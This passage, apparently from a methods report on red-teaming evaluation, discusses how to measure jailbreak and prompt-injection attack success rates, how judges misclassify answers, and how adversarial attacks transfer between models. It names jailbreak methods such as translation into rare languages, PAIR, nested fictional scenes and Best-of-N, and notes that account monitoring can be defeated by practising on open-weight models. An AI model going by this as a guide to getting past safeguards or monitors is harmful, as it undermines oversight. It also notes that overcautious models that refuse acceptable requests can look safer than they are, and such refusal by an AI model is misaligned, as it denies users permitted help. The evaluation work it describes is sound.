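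The system card's separate coding test, which used Gray Swan's adaptive automated attacker, Shade, produced much lower rates. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, had rates of 17.7% at one attempt and 70.0% at 200 with extended thinking. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports Anthropic's later figures for Claude Opus 5 at one and 15 attempts, so they can't simply extend the earlier series.

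A test with few goals can involve thousands of attempts and still give a very imprecise ASR at 200, because each goal contributes only one yes or no. In another of the card's tests, of agents that operate a computer, extra safeguards lowered the ASR of Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% at one attempt, but its ASR at 200 rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. Those last two figures match 12 and 13 out of 14, so the rise probably comes from a single test case.

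### Choosing the number of attempts

The right number of attempts depends on how many times a real attacker could try before someone noticed or blocked them. For a jailbreak on a hosted chat model, the developer can estimate this from its usage limits, how quickly it detects abuse and how easily a banned user can open another account. Anthropic says it monitors Claude Code, its programming agent, for malicious activity and intervenes on accounts when needed. If such monitoring usually stops attackers after 20 suspicious requests, ASR at 20 is more relevant than ASR at 1,000, unless attackers can easily open 50 accounts.

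Blocking can also go directly into the calculation. Suppose that after each failed attempt the service has a probability $q$ of blocking the attacker for good. For a goal with chance $\theta$ per attempt, the attacker succeeds before being blocked with probability

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,q}.$$

Which of the invented systems A and B is safer depends on how often the service detects a failed attempt and blocks the attacker. A's ASR is always 10%, because attacks that succeed against it do so on the first attempt. B's ASR is 67% if the service catches 1% of failures, 17% if it catches 10%, and 4% if it catches half. B becomes the safer system once the service catches more than about 18% of failures. Monitoring is thus much more valuable for a system like B, where attackers need many attempts, than for one like A.

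These limits give little protection if attackers can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and repeatedly try an attack on their own computer without the developer noticing, then use the finished attack on the live product once. The attacker's computing budget then sets the relevant number of attempts, and an ASR at 1 or 10 attempts would badly understate the risk.

For prompt injection, the attacker may need only one attempt per victim. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about 50 successes. The 0.5% rate matters to a user deciding whether to trust an agent with one page, while the company running all 10,000 agents has to plan for about 50 successful attacks.

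If one success could be disastrous, the developer should measure ASR at the largest number of attempts a capable attacker could plausibly make. If each success does only minor harm, ASR at 1 combined with the expected number of attempts is often enough.

Developers rarely know exactly how many attempts an attacker can make, so they should report ASR at several values of $k$, including 1, their best estimate of the limit and perhaps ten times that estimate. They should also state what counts as an attempt, because a new prompt, another response to the same prompt and another message in a long conversation give the attacker different opportunities. If the product blocks suspicious users, the most direct test is to leave blocking on and let the attacker continue until they are blocked.

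## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

A chat model's answers aren't labelled harmful or harmless, so every ASR depends on the judge that decides whether an attack worked. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight jailbreaks on three small models. One of the jailbreaks translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranks first under one judge, with an ASR of 96.0%, and last under another, with an ASR of 2.7%.

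The problems below mostly concern written answers, since code can often check what an agent did.

### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | How it decides | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | A program looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts a success if it finds none | Counts gibberish and evasive answers as successes; misses harmful answers that include an apology | Almost nothing |
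| Trained classifier | A model has learned from labelled examples which answers are harmful | Unreliable on answers unlike its training examples | Low |
| Prompted model | A general chat model reads the request, the answer and some grading instructions | Varies with the model, the instructions and the tone of the answer | Low |
| People | Readers apply written rules | Disagree on borderline answers | High |

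*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* covers the three automatic kinds. The next table gives its results for four of the attacks, averaged over 50 requests and three models.

| Attack | Refusal matching | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
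| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation did so well under refusal matching because the models often misunderstood the task. In 31 of 50 answers, the model Vicuna just translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker.

Refusal matching can also miss successes. The prompted model counted all 50 persuasion attacks on Vicuna as successful, while refusal matching counted 46. Every answer to the other four requests contained one of the listed phrases, perhaps in a disclaimer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another study with a larger gap, in which refusal matching gave a persuasion attack an ASR of zero on every model and a different judge gave it up to 43%.

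The trained classifier and the prompted model each label some attacks successful that the other labels failed, so neither is simply stricter. The study can't show which is right, because nobody checked either against human labels. The prompted model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided the PAIR attack, so its scores for those two attacks are not fully independent.

A model prompted to act as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that it never set its judge's temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. As a result, borderline answers passed on one run and failed on another identical one. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes, such as to an answer's style, could shift a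 safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24.

A developer may also need a judge to apply the developer's own policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can follow different definitions of safety. It notes that researchers rarely check more than whether judges agree with people on simple, fixed benchmarks. Good agreement on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will correctly apply a policy with different rules.

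Researchers usually check the other judges against human labels, but those labels depend on the instructions the labelers receive. Labelers following one set of instructions might count malware that doesn't run as harmful because the model tried to comply, while those following another might count it as useless.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were early to show that many attacks reported as successful had produced little of use to an attacker. Earlier researchers had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had published the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found that most lacked substance or were incoherent.

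They then compared several automatic judges with people. They ran 17 jailbreaks on 60 forbidden requests and four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so they made the fourth Dolphin, whose developers had trained it to drop its safety training, to ensure that the test included some harmful answers. Five people rated each of 1,361 answers, and the team took the median rating for each answer and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

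The table shows how far some judges' average scores were above or below the human averages. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Model prompted to check for refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
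| Model prompted to rate harm (GPT-4 Judge) | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Refusal matching exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, and it also tended to rank the less harmful ones higher, so a researcher using it could have picked the wrong attack to defend against. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that the jailbreaks that best overcome refusals also tend to make the model's answers worse, an effect that later work called the jailbreak tax.

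Their own judge scores the quality of an answer as well as whether the model refused. It rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the two ratings, the score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer that is completely vague and unconvincing. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so even a full score doesn't prove that the attacker got working instructions.

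The judge performed well partly because Souly and colleagues designed it to measure the same idea of harm that they asked people to rate. Its average error is also small partly because scores that were too high and too low cancel out. On answers that people rated above zero, the prompted version was off by about 0.20 on average. The study also doesn't show that the models were safe, since in a separate test, taking the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on all three models, including GPT-4o.

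### How a judge's errors change the ASR

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge correctly marks a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real successes, which adds $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$ to the measured rate. It also wrongly marks a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures, which adds $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. The expected ASR is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

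Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$ on the right, so an evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, where attacks succeed half the time on both. The judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each system, but it makes different kinds of error on the two, so the measured ASRs differ by 14 percentage points. The error rates below are derived from their figures.

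| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The correction gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60=50\%$ for A and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60=50\%$ for B. It works only if the evaluator uses separate error rates for each system. An evaluator who pooled the two systems would use a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23 for both, and would get 38% for A and 62% for B, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23.

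Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, though this rarely happened with other models. In the same study, one jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. The two judges therefore rank the models' safety in opposite orders, and the ASRs alone don't show which ranking is correct.

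The choice of attack, like the choice of system, can affect how many false positives the judge produces. A jailbreak that adds a string of nonsense to the prompt may produce more garbled answers than one written in plain English, and the judge may mistake some of these for successful attacks. In another study, the judge counted answers as successful attacks even when they contained only markers for unknown text or the end of a text, until the researchers filtered them out.

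Correcting the ASR by dividing by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ also magnifies its chance errors. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points if the difference is 0.6, and five points if it is 0.2. If a judge labels real successes and real failures as successes equally often, its labels give no information about the true ASR, and no formula can correct for this. The TPR and FPR are also estimates, so a small labelled sample can produce a corrected ASR below zero.

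### False positives over many attempts

A low false positive rate isn't low enough when the attacker gets many attempts and any flagged answer counts. Suppose a system is perfectly safe and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, the share of goals that appear to succeed within 100 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Keeping this below 5% would require a false positive rate of about one in 2,000, which is too low to confirm by labelling a few hundred answers. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since a judge may misread the same kind of answer to the same request every time. This would make the total smaller by an unknown amount.

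*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows something similar on a real model. When Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 unmodified requests once, the ASR was zero under all three judges. When it answered each request 100 times, the ASR was 100% under refusal matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the prompted model. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the real figure at about 42%. Repeating the requests did produce harmful answers, but the ASR under refusal matching was more than twice that estimate.

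An evaluator can avoid most of this inflation by having people read the answers that the judge flagged for each goal, stopping at the first real success. This takes far less work than reading every answer, but it won't find successes that the judge missed.

### Judges that do little better than chance

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue that judges are much less reliable on attacked models than their published accuracies suggest. The team ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

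Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful did not help much. Using several judges did not help much either, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

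The errors also changed a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N makes random changes to the letters of a request and samples many answers, up to 10,000 per request in this study. In one comparison it had the highest ASR, but it fell to last place when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful.

That comparison is less damaging to Best-of-N than it seems, because multiplying by precision treats each goal as if it had one flagged answer, while an attack that samples thousands of answers may get many. If 20% of flagged answers are real successes and the errors are independent, a goal with ten flagged answers has an 89% chance of at least one real success. Best-of-N may therefore deserve to rank last only if the attacker stops at the first flagged answer. Schwinn and colleagues recognise the general point and recommend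 collecting several flagged answers for each request.

The near-chance accuracies also need careful reading, because the team only labelled answers that the trained StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. They did this to save money, since most attacks fail and labelling every answer would have mostly meant confirming obvious refusals. But this removed the easy cases, so the experiment measures how well a second judge can separate the first judge's real successes from its mistakes, which is much harder than judging all the answers.

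A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which answers are used to test it. In an invented example, 1,000 answers include 900 plain refusals, and the first judge flags the other 100, of which 50 are harmful. A second judge clears all 900 refusals, flags 30 of the 50 harmful answers and wrongly flags 25 of the other 50. It is right about 55% of the 100 answers that the first judge flagged, and about 95.5% of all answers. Neither figure gives a fair picture by itself, because neither shows that 25 of the 55 successes the second judge reports are false.

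The study can't give any judge's recall on all answers either. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that a judge finds. Nobody labelled the answers that the StrongREJECT judge passed as safe, and some of them may have been harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also gets one of its basic figures wrong. It reports that the labelled set has 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also says that the number of answers falls as the harm score rises, so the counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. If so, nearly four in five of the answers that the StrongREJECT judge flagged were harmless. If the counts are swapped instead, only about one in five were. The paper's ICML conference page repeats the total but doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The team has released its data, so readers can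 check the figure by counting the labels.

### A study with very different results

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same HarmBench classifier and three small chat models prompted to act as judges. The test used 596 answers from HarmBench's own validation set, each labeled by three people. The classifier was 90% accurate. Based on the published recall and counts, about 270 of the answers were harmful, so the true success rate in the set is about 45%. The last two columns of the table are calculated in the same way.

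| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The same answers produce an attack success rate (ASR) from 3% to 53%, depending on which model judges them. The classifier flags too many answers as successful attacks, while the prompted models fail to catch too many that did succeed.

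Gao also tried to fool the judges by adding harmless text around harmful answers. A refusal sentence at the start changed the prompted models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of the cases they had got right, but almost never changed the classifier's. However, an attack that used the classifier's internal gradients changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people read 80 of the answers that had fooled a judge and, after settling five disagreements, found all 80 still harmful. An attack that is improved using a judge's scores may therefore become better at fooling the judge instead of the model.

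Gao recommends classifiers over prompted models, but the evidence is weak. The study is a preprint by one author at a company. All three prompted models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models or better instructions might do much better. Souly and colleagues' prompted judge, which used GPT-4o-mini, had almost no average bias. The test also favoured the HarmBench classifier, because the answers came from the set that its developers built to validate it.

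Both studies can be right about that classifier. Gao tested it on a broad mix of answers, including easy ones, while Schwinn and colleagues used only answers that another judge had already flagged. The studies may also have used different labelling rules. Schwinn's team counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work.

A judge's precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. In Gao's test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers, and its precision was 83.5% because nearly half of the answers were harmful. If only 5% were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 24%. Even a fairly good judge can easily have low precision when an attack samples thousands of answers and most are refusals.

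### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

Both studies recommend multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives, but it leaves out the real successes that the judge missed. Precision is $\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha/\mathrm{ASR}$, so

$$\mathrm{ASR}\times\mathrm{precision}=\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha.$$

The corrected ASR is close to the true rate only if the judge finds nearly all the successes. For the HarmBench classifier, the correction moves the ASR from 52.9% to 44.1%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it moves the ASR from 36.2% to 29.4%, further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix low recall, but still ends the paper by recommending a precision-corrected ASR, without making an exception for judges with low recall.

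An evaluator also can't apply the precision from one test to another. Suppose the true success rate on a new system is 5% and the HarmBench classifier has the same error rates as in Gao's test. The measured ASR would be about 20%. Multiplying that by the old precision of 0.835 would give 17%, while the formula that uses both TPR and FPR would correctly give 5%.

### Checking whether the goals are really forbidden

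Even a perfect judge of compliance gives a misleading ASR if the list includes requests that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Chu and colleagues' list of 160 requests. Models answered 31% to 52% of these requests without a jailbreak, and more than 80% in some categories. The adult-content requests included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy forbids.

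Only one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and Llama 3 refused it. Many of the others asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden but didn't give it enough detail to do it. When asked for persuasive campaign phone scripts, Llama 3 gave a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such cases borderline, and a judge that counts them all as violations will overstate the risk.

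Including acceptable requests among the attack goals can also make an overcautious model look safer. Suppose 30% of the requests on a list are acceptable, and two models each comply with 10% of the forbidden ones. The first model answers every acceptable request and the second refuses half of them. Their ASRs are 37% and 22%, although they are equally resistant to forbidden requests.

Souly and colleagues found other faults in popular lists. AdvBench has 520 requests, 24 of them for bomb-making instructions, so that one topic has a large influence on the result. Duplicates are hard to remove completely. The 50 AdvBench requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* come from a subset that earlier researchers had cleaned of near-duplicates, yet three still ask how to make explosives. Another list includes a request to say whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but gives no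 symptoms. If no model could answer a request properly, including it lowers the ASR under a judge that checks for useful content, but may raise it under refusal matching.

StrongREJECT's list has 313 requests in six categories that all the major providers prohibited at the time. Souly and colleagues checked that leading models refused the requests and that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. The second condition makes answers easy to mark and safe to publish, but it also means the list doesn't test whether a jailbreak can extract dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Companies also change their policies, so evaluators need to recheck an old list before reusing it.

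### A procedure for checking a judge

The following steps apply to each system in a comparison, and to each attack if the comparison is between attacks.

1. Write down what counts as success before reading any answers, including whether an answer has to be correct and usable.
2. Check each goal against the policy that it is supposed to break. Remove goals that a model may properly answer, and merge duplicates.
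3. Save every answer and score them all with the same version of the judge, the same instructions and the same settings. If the judge is a prompted model, score some answers several times to see how often its verdict changes.
4. Draw a random sample of the answers that the judge flagged and another of those it passed.
5. Ask at least two people to label both samples without telling them which system or attack produced an answer, or what the judge decided. Report how often they disagreed and how they settled it.
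6. Use a different judge for the final score if the attack used the first one to choose or improve its prompts.

The two samples give a direct estimate of the true rate. Let $p$ be the share of flagged answers that people consider real successes, and $u$ the share of passed answers that they do. Then

$$\hat\alpha=\mathrm{ASR}\times p+(1-\mathrm{ASR})\times u.$$

The first term is the usual precision correction, and the second adds the successes the judge missed. In this invented example, the judge gives both systems an ASR of 20%, and people label 100 flagged answers and 200 passed answers from each system.

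| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 20% | 20% |
| Real successes among flagged answers | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Real successes among passed answers | 20 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| ASR × precision | 16% | 18% |
| Estimated true rate | 24% | 19% |

The judge's labels show no difference between the systems, and the precision correction makes C look slightly safer. Including the missed successes makes D look safer by about five points, plus or minus about four. Most of that uncertainty comes from C's passed answers, so an evaluator with money for more labels should spend it on labeling more of those.

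When the attack success rate counts goals achieved within several attempts, people check the results goal by goal. They read the answers flagged as successes for each goal the attacker apparently achieved, and a sample of the answers for each of the other goals. A goal counts as achieved after one real success, so finding none in a sample doesn't prove that the system resisted every attempt.

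## Measuring whether attacks transfer between models

The transfer rate measures how often attacks built on one model, the surrogate, also work on another, the target. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), it can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. Because the rate depends on the attack and both models, it is of little use as a measure of the target alone.

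### Why attacks transfer

Models that learn the same task tend to rely on similar features and to separate the classes in similar places. A change that pushes an input across one model's boundary therefore often pushes it across another's. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that this happens even between very different kinds of model. They trained five kinds of classifier, including neural networks and decision trees, to read handwritten digits. Depending on the pair, between 0.82% and over 90% of the attacks built on one kind fooled another. Attacks also transferred between five neural networks that each learned from a different set of 10,000 digits. For every pair of networks, at least 49% of the attacks built on one fooled the other.

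A short calculation shows what transfer depends on. Suppose the attacker makes a small change of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. If $\theta$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_f\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_f\|_2\cos\theta.$$

A white-box attacker follows the target's own gradient, so $\cos\theta=1$. Without that access, the attacker needs a target whose loss is steep and a surrogate whose gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) identified both factors and found that a complex surrogate, whose loss changes erratically, tends to produce attacks that transfer less well.

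The formula only covers small changes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied five large networks for ImageNet photographs and found that their gradients were nearly at right angles, so the formula predicts almost no transfer. The smallest successful changes did transfer poorly, but most attacks transferred when typical changes were about 23 brightness steps out of 255. They also found that the networks' decision boundaries lined up well even though their gradients did not, which partly explains why the larger changes transferred.

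### Which attacks to count

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator builds 1,000 attacks on a surrogate model, and 800 of them fool it. Of those 800, 240 also fool the target model, as do 20 of the 200 that failed on the surrogate. The transfer rate is 30% (240/800) if the evaluator counts only the attacks that fooled the surrogate, and 26% (260/1,000) if the evaluator counts all of them.

Researchers have used both rates. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 image classifiers and counted every attack, including those that had failed on the source model. In the experiment with the separate training sets, Papernot's team tuned the attacks until nearly all of them fooled the source model, which makes the two rates almost equal.

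The two rates can also rank attacks differently. Suppose a second attack fools the surrogate 400 times in 1,000, and 160 of these and 30 others fool the target. Its transfer rate is 40% of the attacks that worked on the surrogate, but 19% of all attacks. A larger share of its successes carry over than of the first attack's, but it fools the target less often. In practice, when Su and colleagues raised the confidence margin required for an attack, it failed more often on the surrogate, but untargeted transfer improved.

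The 30% is the better measure of whether two models share weaknesses, while the 26% is closer to what an attacker who sends everything would achieve. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly, to exclude mistakes that the target makes without an attack.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

Untargeted attacks transfer far more easily than targeted ones, which have to produce the same chosen label on both models. The table shows the average transfer rates Wang and colleagues measured from one ordinary network, ResNet-50, to three others. Unlike PGD, the OPS attack was designed to transfer.

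| Attacker's aim | $L_\infty$ budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A chosen label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen label | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Both attacks succeeded on the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every row, so where the figures are low, it is because the attacks did not transfer.

Wang and colleagues recommend the smaller budget for untargeted tests. They argue that a change of 16/255 can damage a picture enough to confuse almost any model, even if the models share no particular weakness. This seems to be at most part of the explanation for their own results. PGD reached only 6.2% with the same budget, so general damage can hardly account for OPS's 71.9%, unless OPS damages pictures in some more harmful way. Random noise of the same size would be a useful baseline.

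The definition of a targeted success also varies. In their main results, Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target model ranks the attacker's label first, while Su and colleagues accept the label anywhere in the model's top five.

Better attacks can greatly increase targeted transfer. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports a rate of 47.07% between two networks for an attack that uses a separate network trained to generate the changes. In its comparison, the best earlier attack that worked on one image at a time reached about 5%. A claim that targeted attacks "don't transfer" should therefore specify which attack was used.

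### Transfer can be much stronger in one direction

Attacks may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues' results for two networks, converted from accuracy to untargeted success rates, show this.

| Attack built on | Success on ResNet-152 | Success on GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 89% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 100% |

The changes were about the same size in both directions. With a faster, one-step attack, the rates were 88% from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet and 75% the other way, so the gap between the two directions depends on the attack as well as the models. A single figure for "transfer between ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet" would not show how the rate varies with direction and attack.

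Similar designs don't guarantee that attacks will transfer. Su and colleagues found transfer rates close to 100% between networks of different depths in some families, but attacks on the VGG family also transferred well to all the other networks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, attacks built on a VGG network fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than attacks built on the two larger ResNets.

Training can affect transfer more than design does. Wang and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. At a budget of 4/255, PGD attacks built on the normal network succeeded against the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and attacks built on the adversarially trained network succeeded against the normal one 5.6% of the time. An evaluator who tests a defended model with attacks built on its undefended version may therefore find almost no transfer,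 even if attacks built on another defended model would work.

### What a low transfer rate can mean

A low transfer rate has at least three possible explanations:

- The target is robust, so few attacks of any kind would fool it.
- The surrogate is too unlike the target.
- The attack is weak, or it has over-fitted to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that the target doesn't share.

Only the first explanation favors the defender, and a low transfer rate can't establish it. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat transferred attacks as a weak test. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, for example, targeted attacks built on ResNet-152 transferred less well to ResNet-18 than to ResNet-50, although ResNet-18 is the weaker model.

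How strong a defence appears can depend on the surrogate used to build the attack. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, which are programs that clean a picture before it goes to a classifier. One of them, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. With the same attack method, target and budget, attacks got past DiffPure 7.4% of the time when built through a purifier that blurs the picture, and 63.6% of the time when built through DDIM, another diffusion-based purifier.

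Over-fitting is hard to detect from the surrogate alone. Suya, Suri and colleagues ran 11 transfer attacks for much longer than usual in *SoK*, their survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. Within moments, the attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time, but their success on the target was still low. With more steps, one attack's targeted success rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. An evaluator who stopped as soon as the surrogate failed would have badly underestimated that attack.

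More steps don't always help. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked at around ten steps, even though the surrogate's loss kept rising. A pure transfer attacker can't see that peak, so an evaluator who reports the best step for each target is giving the attacker extra information. Choosing the stopping point on a third model would avoid this.

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time instead of the number of steps. In their tests, the MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better when both ran for the same time.

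### Choosing the surrogate

The surrogate should be the closest model to the target that a real attacker could obtain. If a company built the target by fine-tuning a public model, that public model is the obvious choice. If the target was adversarially trained, the test should include surrogates that were too.

Attackers can also search for a change that fools several surrogates at once, since such a change is more likely to exploit a weakness that the target shares. Liu and colleagues used this method to get a large share of their targeted attacks to transfer, whereas targeted attacks built on a single network almost never did. Some of the attacks also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data the researchers didn't know.

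An attacker who can query the target can train a surrogate to copy it. Papernot and colleagues did this with 800 queries to each of two classifiers, one on Amazon's service and one on Google's. Attacks built on the copies fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time. Both classifiers were simple, and Suya and colleagues report that such copying has failed on complex image tasks.

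Evaluators often try several surrogates and report only the one whose attacks transfer best. This reasonably estimates what a lucky or well-informed attacker could do, but an attacker with no access to the target wouldn't know which surrogate to pick. Reporting results for every surrogate-target pair shows both the best case and the typical one.

### Dividing by the white-box success rate

If a target resists most white-box attacks, few transferred attacks can succeed on it, however similar the surrogate is. Wang and colleagues adjust for this with a normalised rate:

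$$\mathrm{nTASR}=\frac{\mathrm{TASR}}{\mathrm{WASR}_t}.$$

TASR is the success rate on the target for attacks built on the surrogate, and $\mathrm{WASR}_t$ is the rate for attacks built on the target itself. A normalised rate near 100% means that attacks built without the target's weights succeed almost as often as attacks built with them.

The adjustment can lead to a very different conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested systems that answer questions about pictures and differ only in their visual encoder, the part that processes the image. Attacks built on a system with an encoder called FARE made a system with the SimCLIP encoder answer wrongly 11.6% of the time. White-box attacks on the SimCLIP system succeeded 12.8% of the time, so the normalised rate is 11.6 divided by 12.8, or 91%. The system did resist most attacks, as the raw rate shows, but the normalised rate shows that keeping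 its weights secret gave it almost no further protection.

A weak white-box attack in the denominator inflates the normalised rate. Between two of the adversarially trained classifiers, PGD has a transfer rate of 6.8% and a white-box rate of 32.2%, which gives a normalised rate of 21%. OPS has a transfer rate of 8.8% and a white-box rate of 13.4%, which gives 66%. OPS's normalised rate is three times as high mainly because OPS is a weak white-box attack. Dividing its transfer rate by PGD's white-box rate gives 27%, which is a fairer estimate. Evaluators should divide by the white-box rate of the strongest attack they have, whichever attack they transfer.

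A high normalised rate also doesn't mean that both attacks succeed on the same inputs. In the FARE example, the two rates correspond to 58 and 64 successes out of 500, and the 58 may not all be among the 64. The small counts make the ratio imprecise.

### Whether one breach exposes a family of defences

From these experiments, Wang and colleagues conclude that defences trained or designed for similar goals have similar remaining weaknesses, so an attack that breaks one can also break the others. This would matter to a company that uses a published method but keeps its defence secret, and to one that switches randomly between several defences.

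The evidence is strongest for purifiers. Ordinary PGD attacks, built on the classifier without any purifier, succeeded on average 16.5% of the time against eight purifiers, while attacks built through DDIM succeeded 79.5% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the undefended classifier. The eight purifiers included blurring, JPEG compression and diffusion models, so the weakness affected more than one kind of purifier.

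But every purifier fed into the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing the classifier can't fully explain the transfer, because attacks built through a simple blur used the same classifier and mostly failed against the diffusion purifiers. This shows that a shared classifier isn't enough for transfer, but it leaves open whether attacks would still transfer if the target used a different, private classifier, as many companies do.

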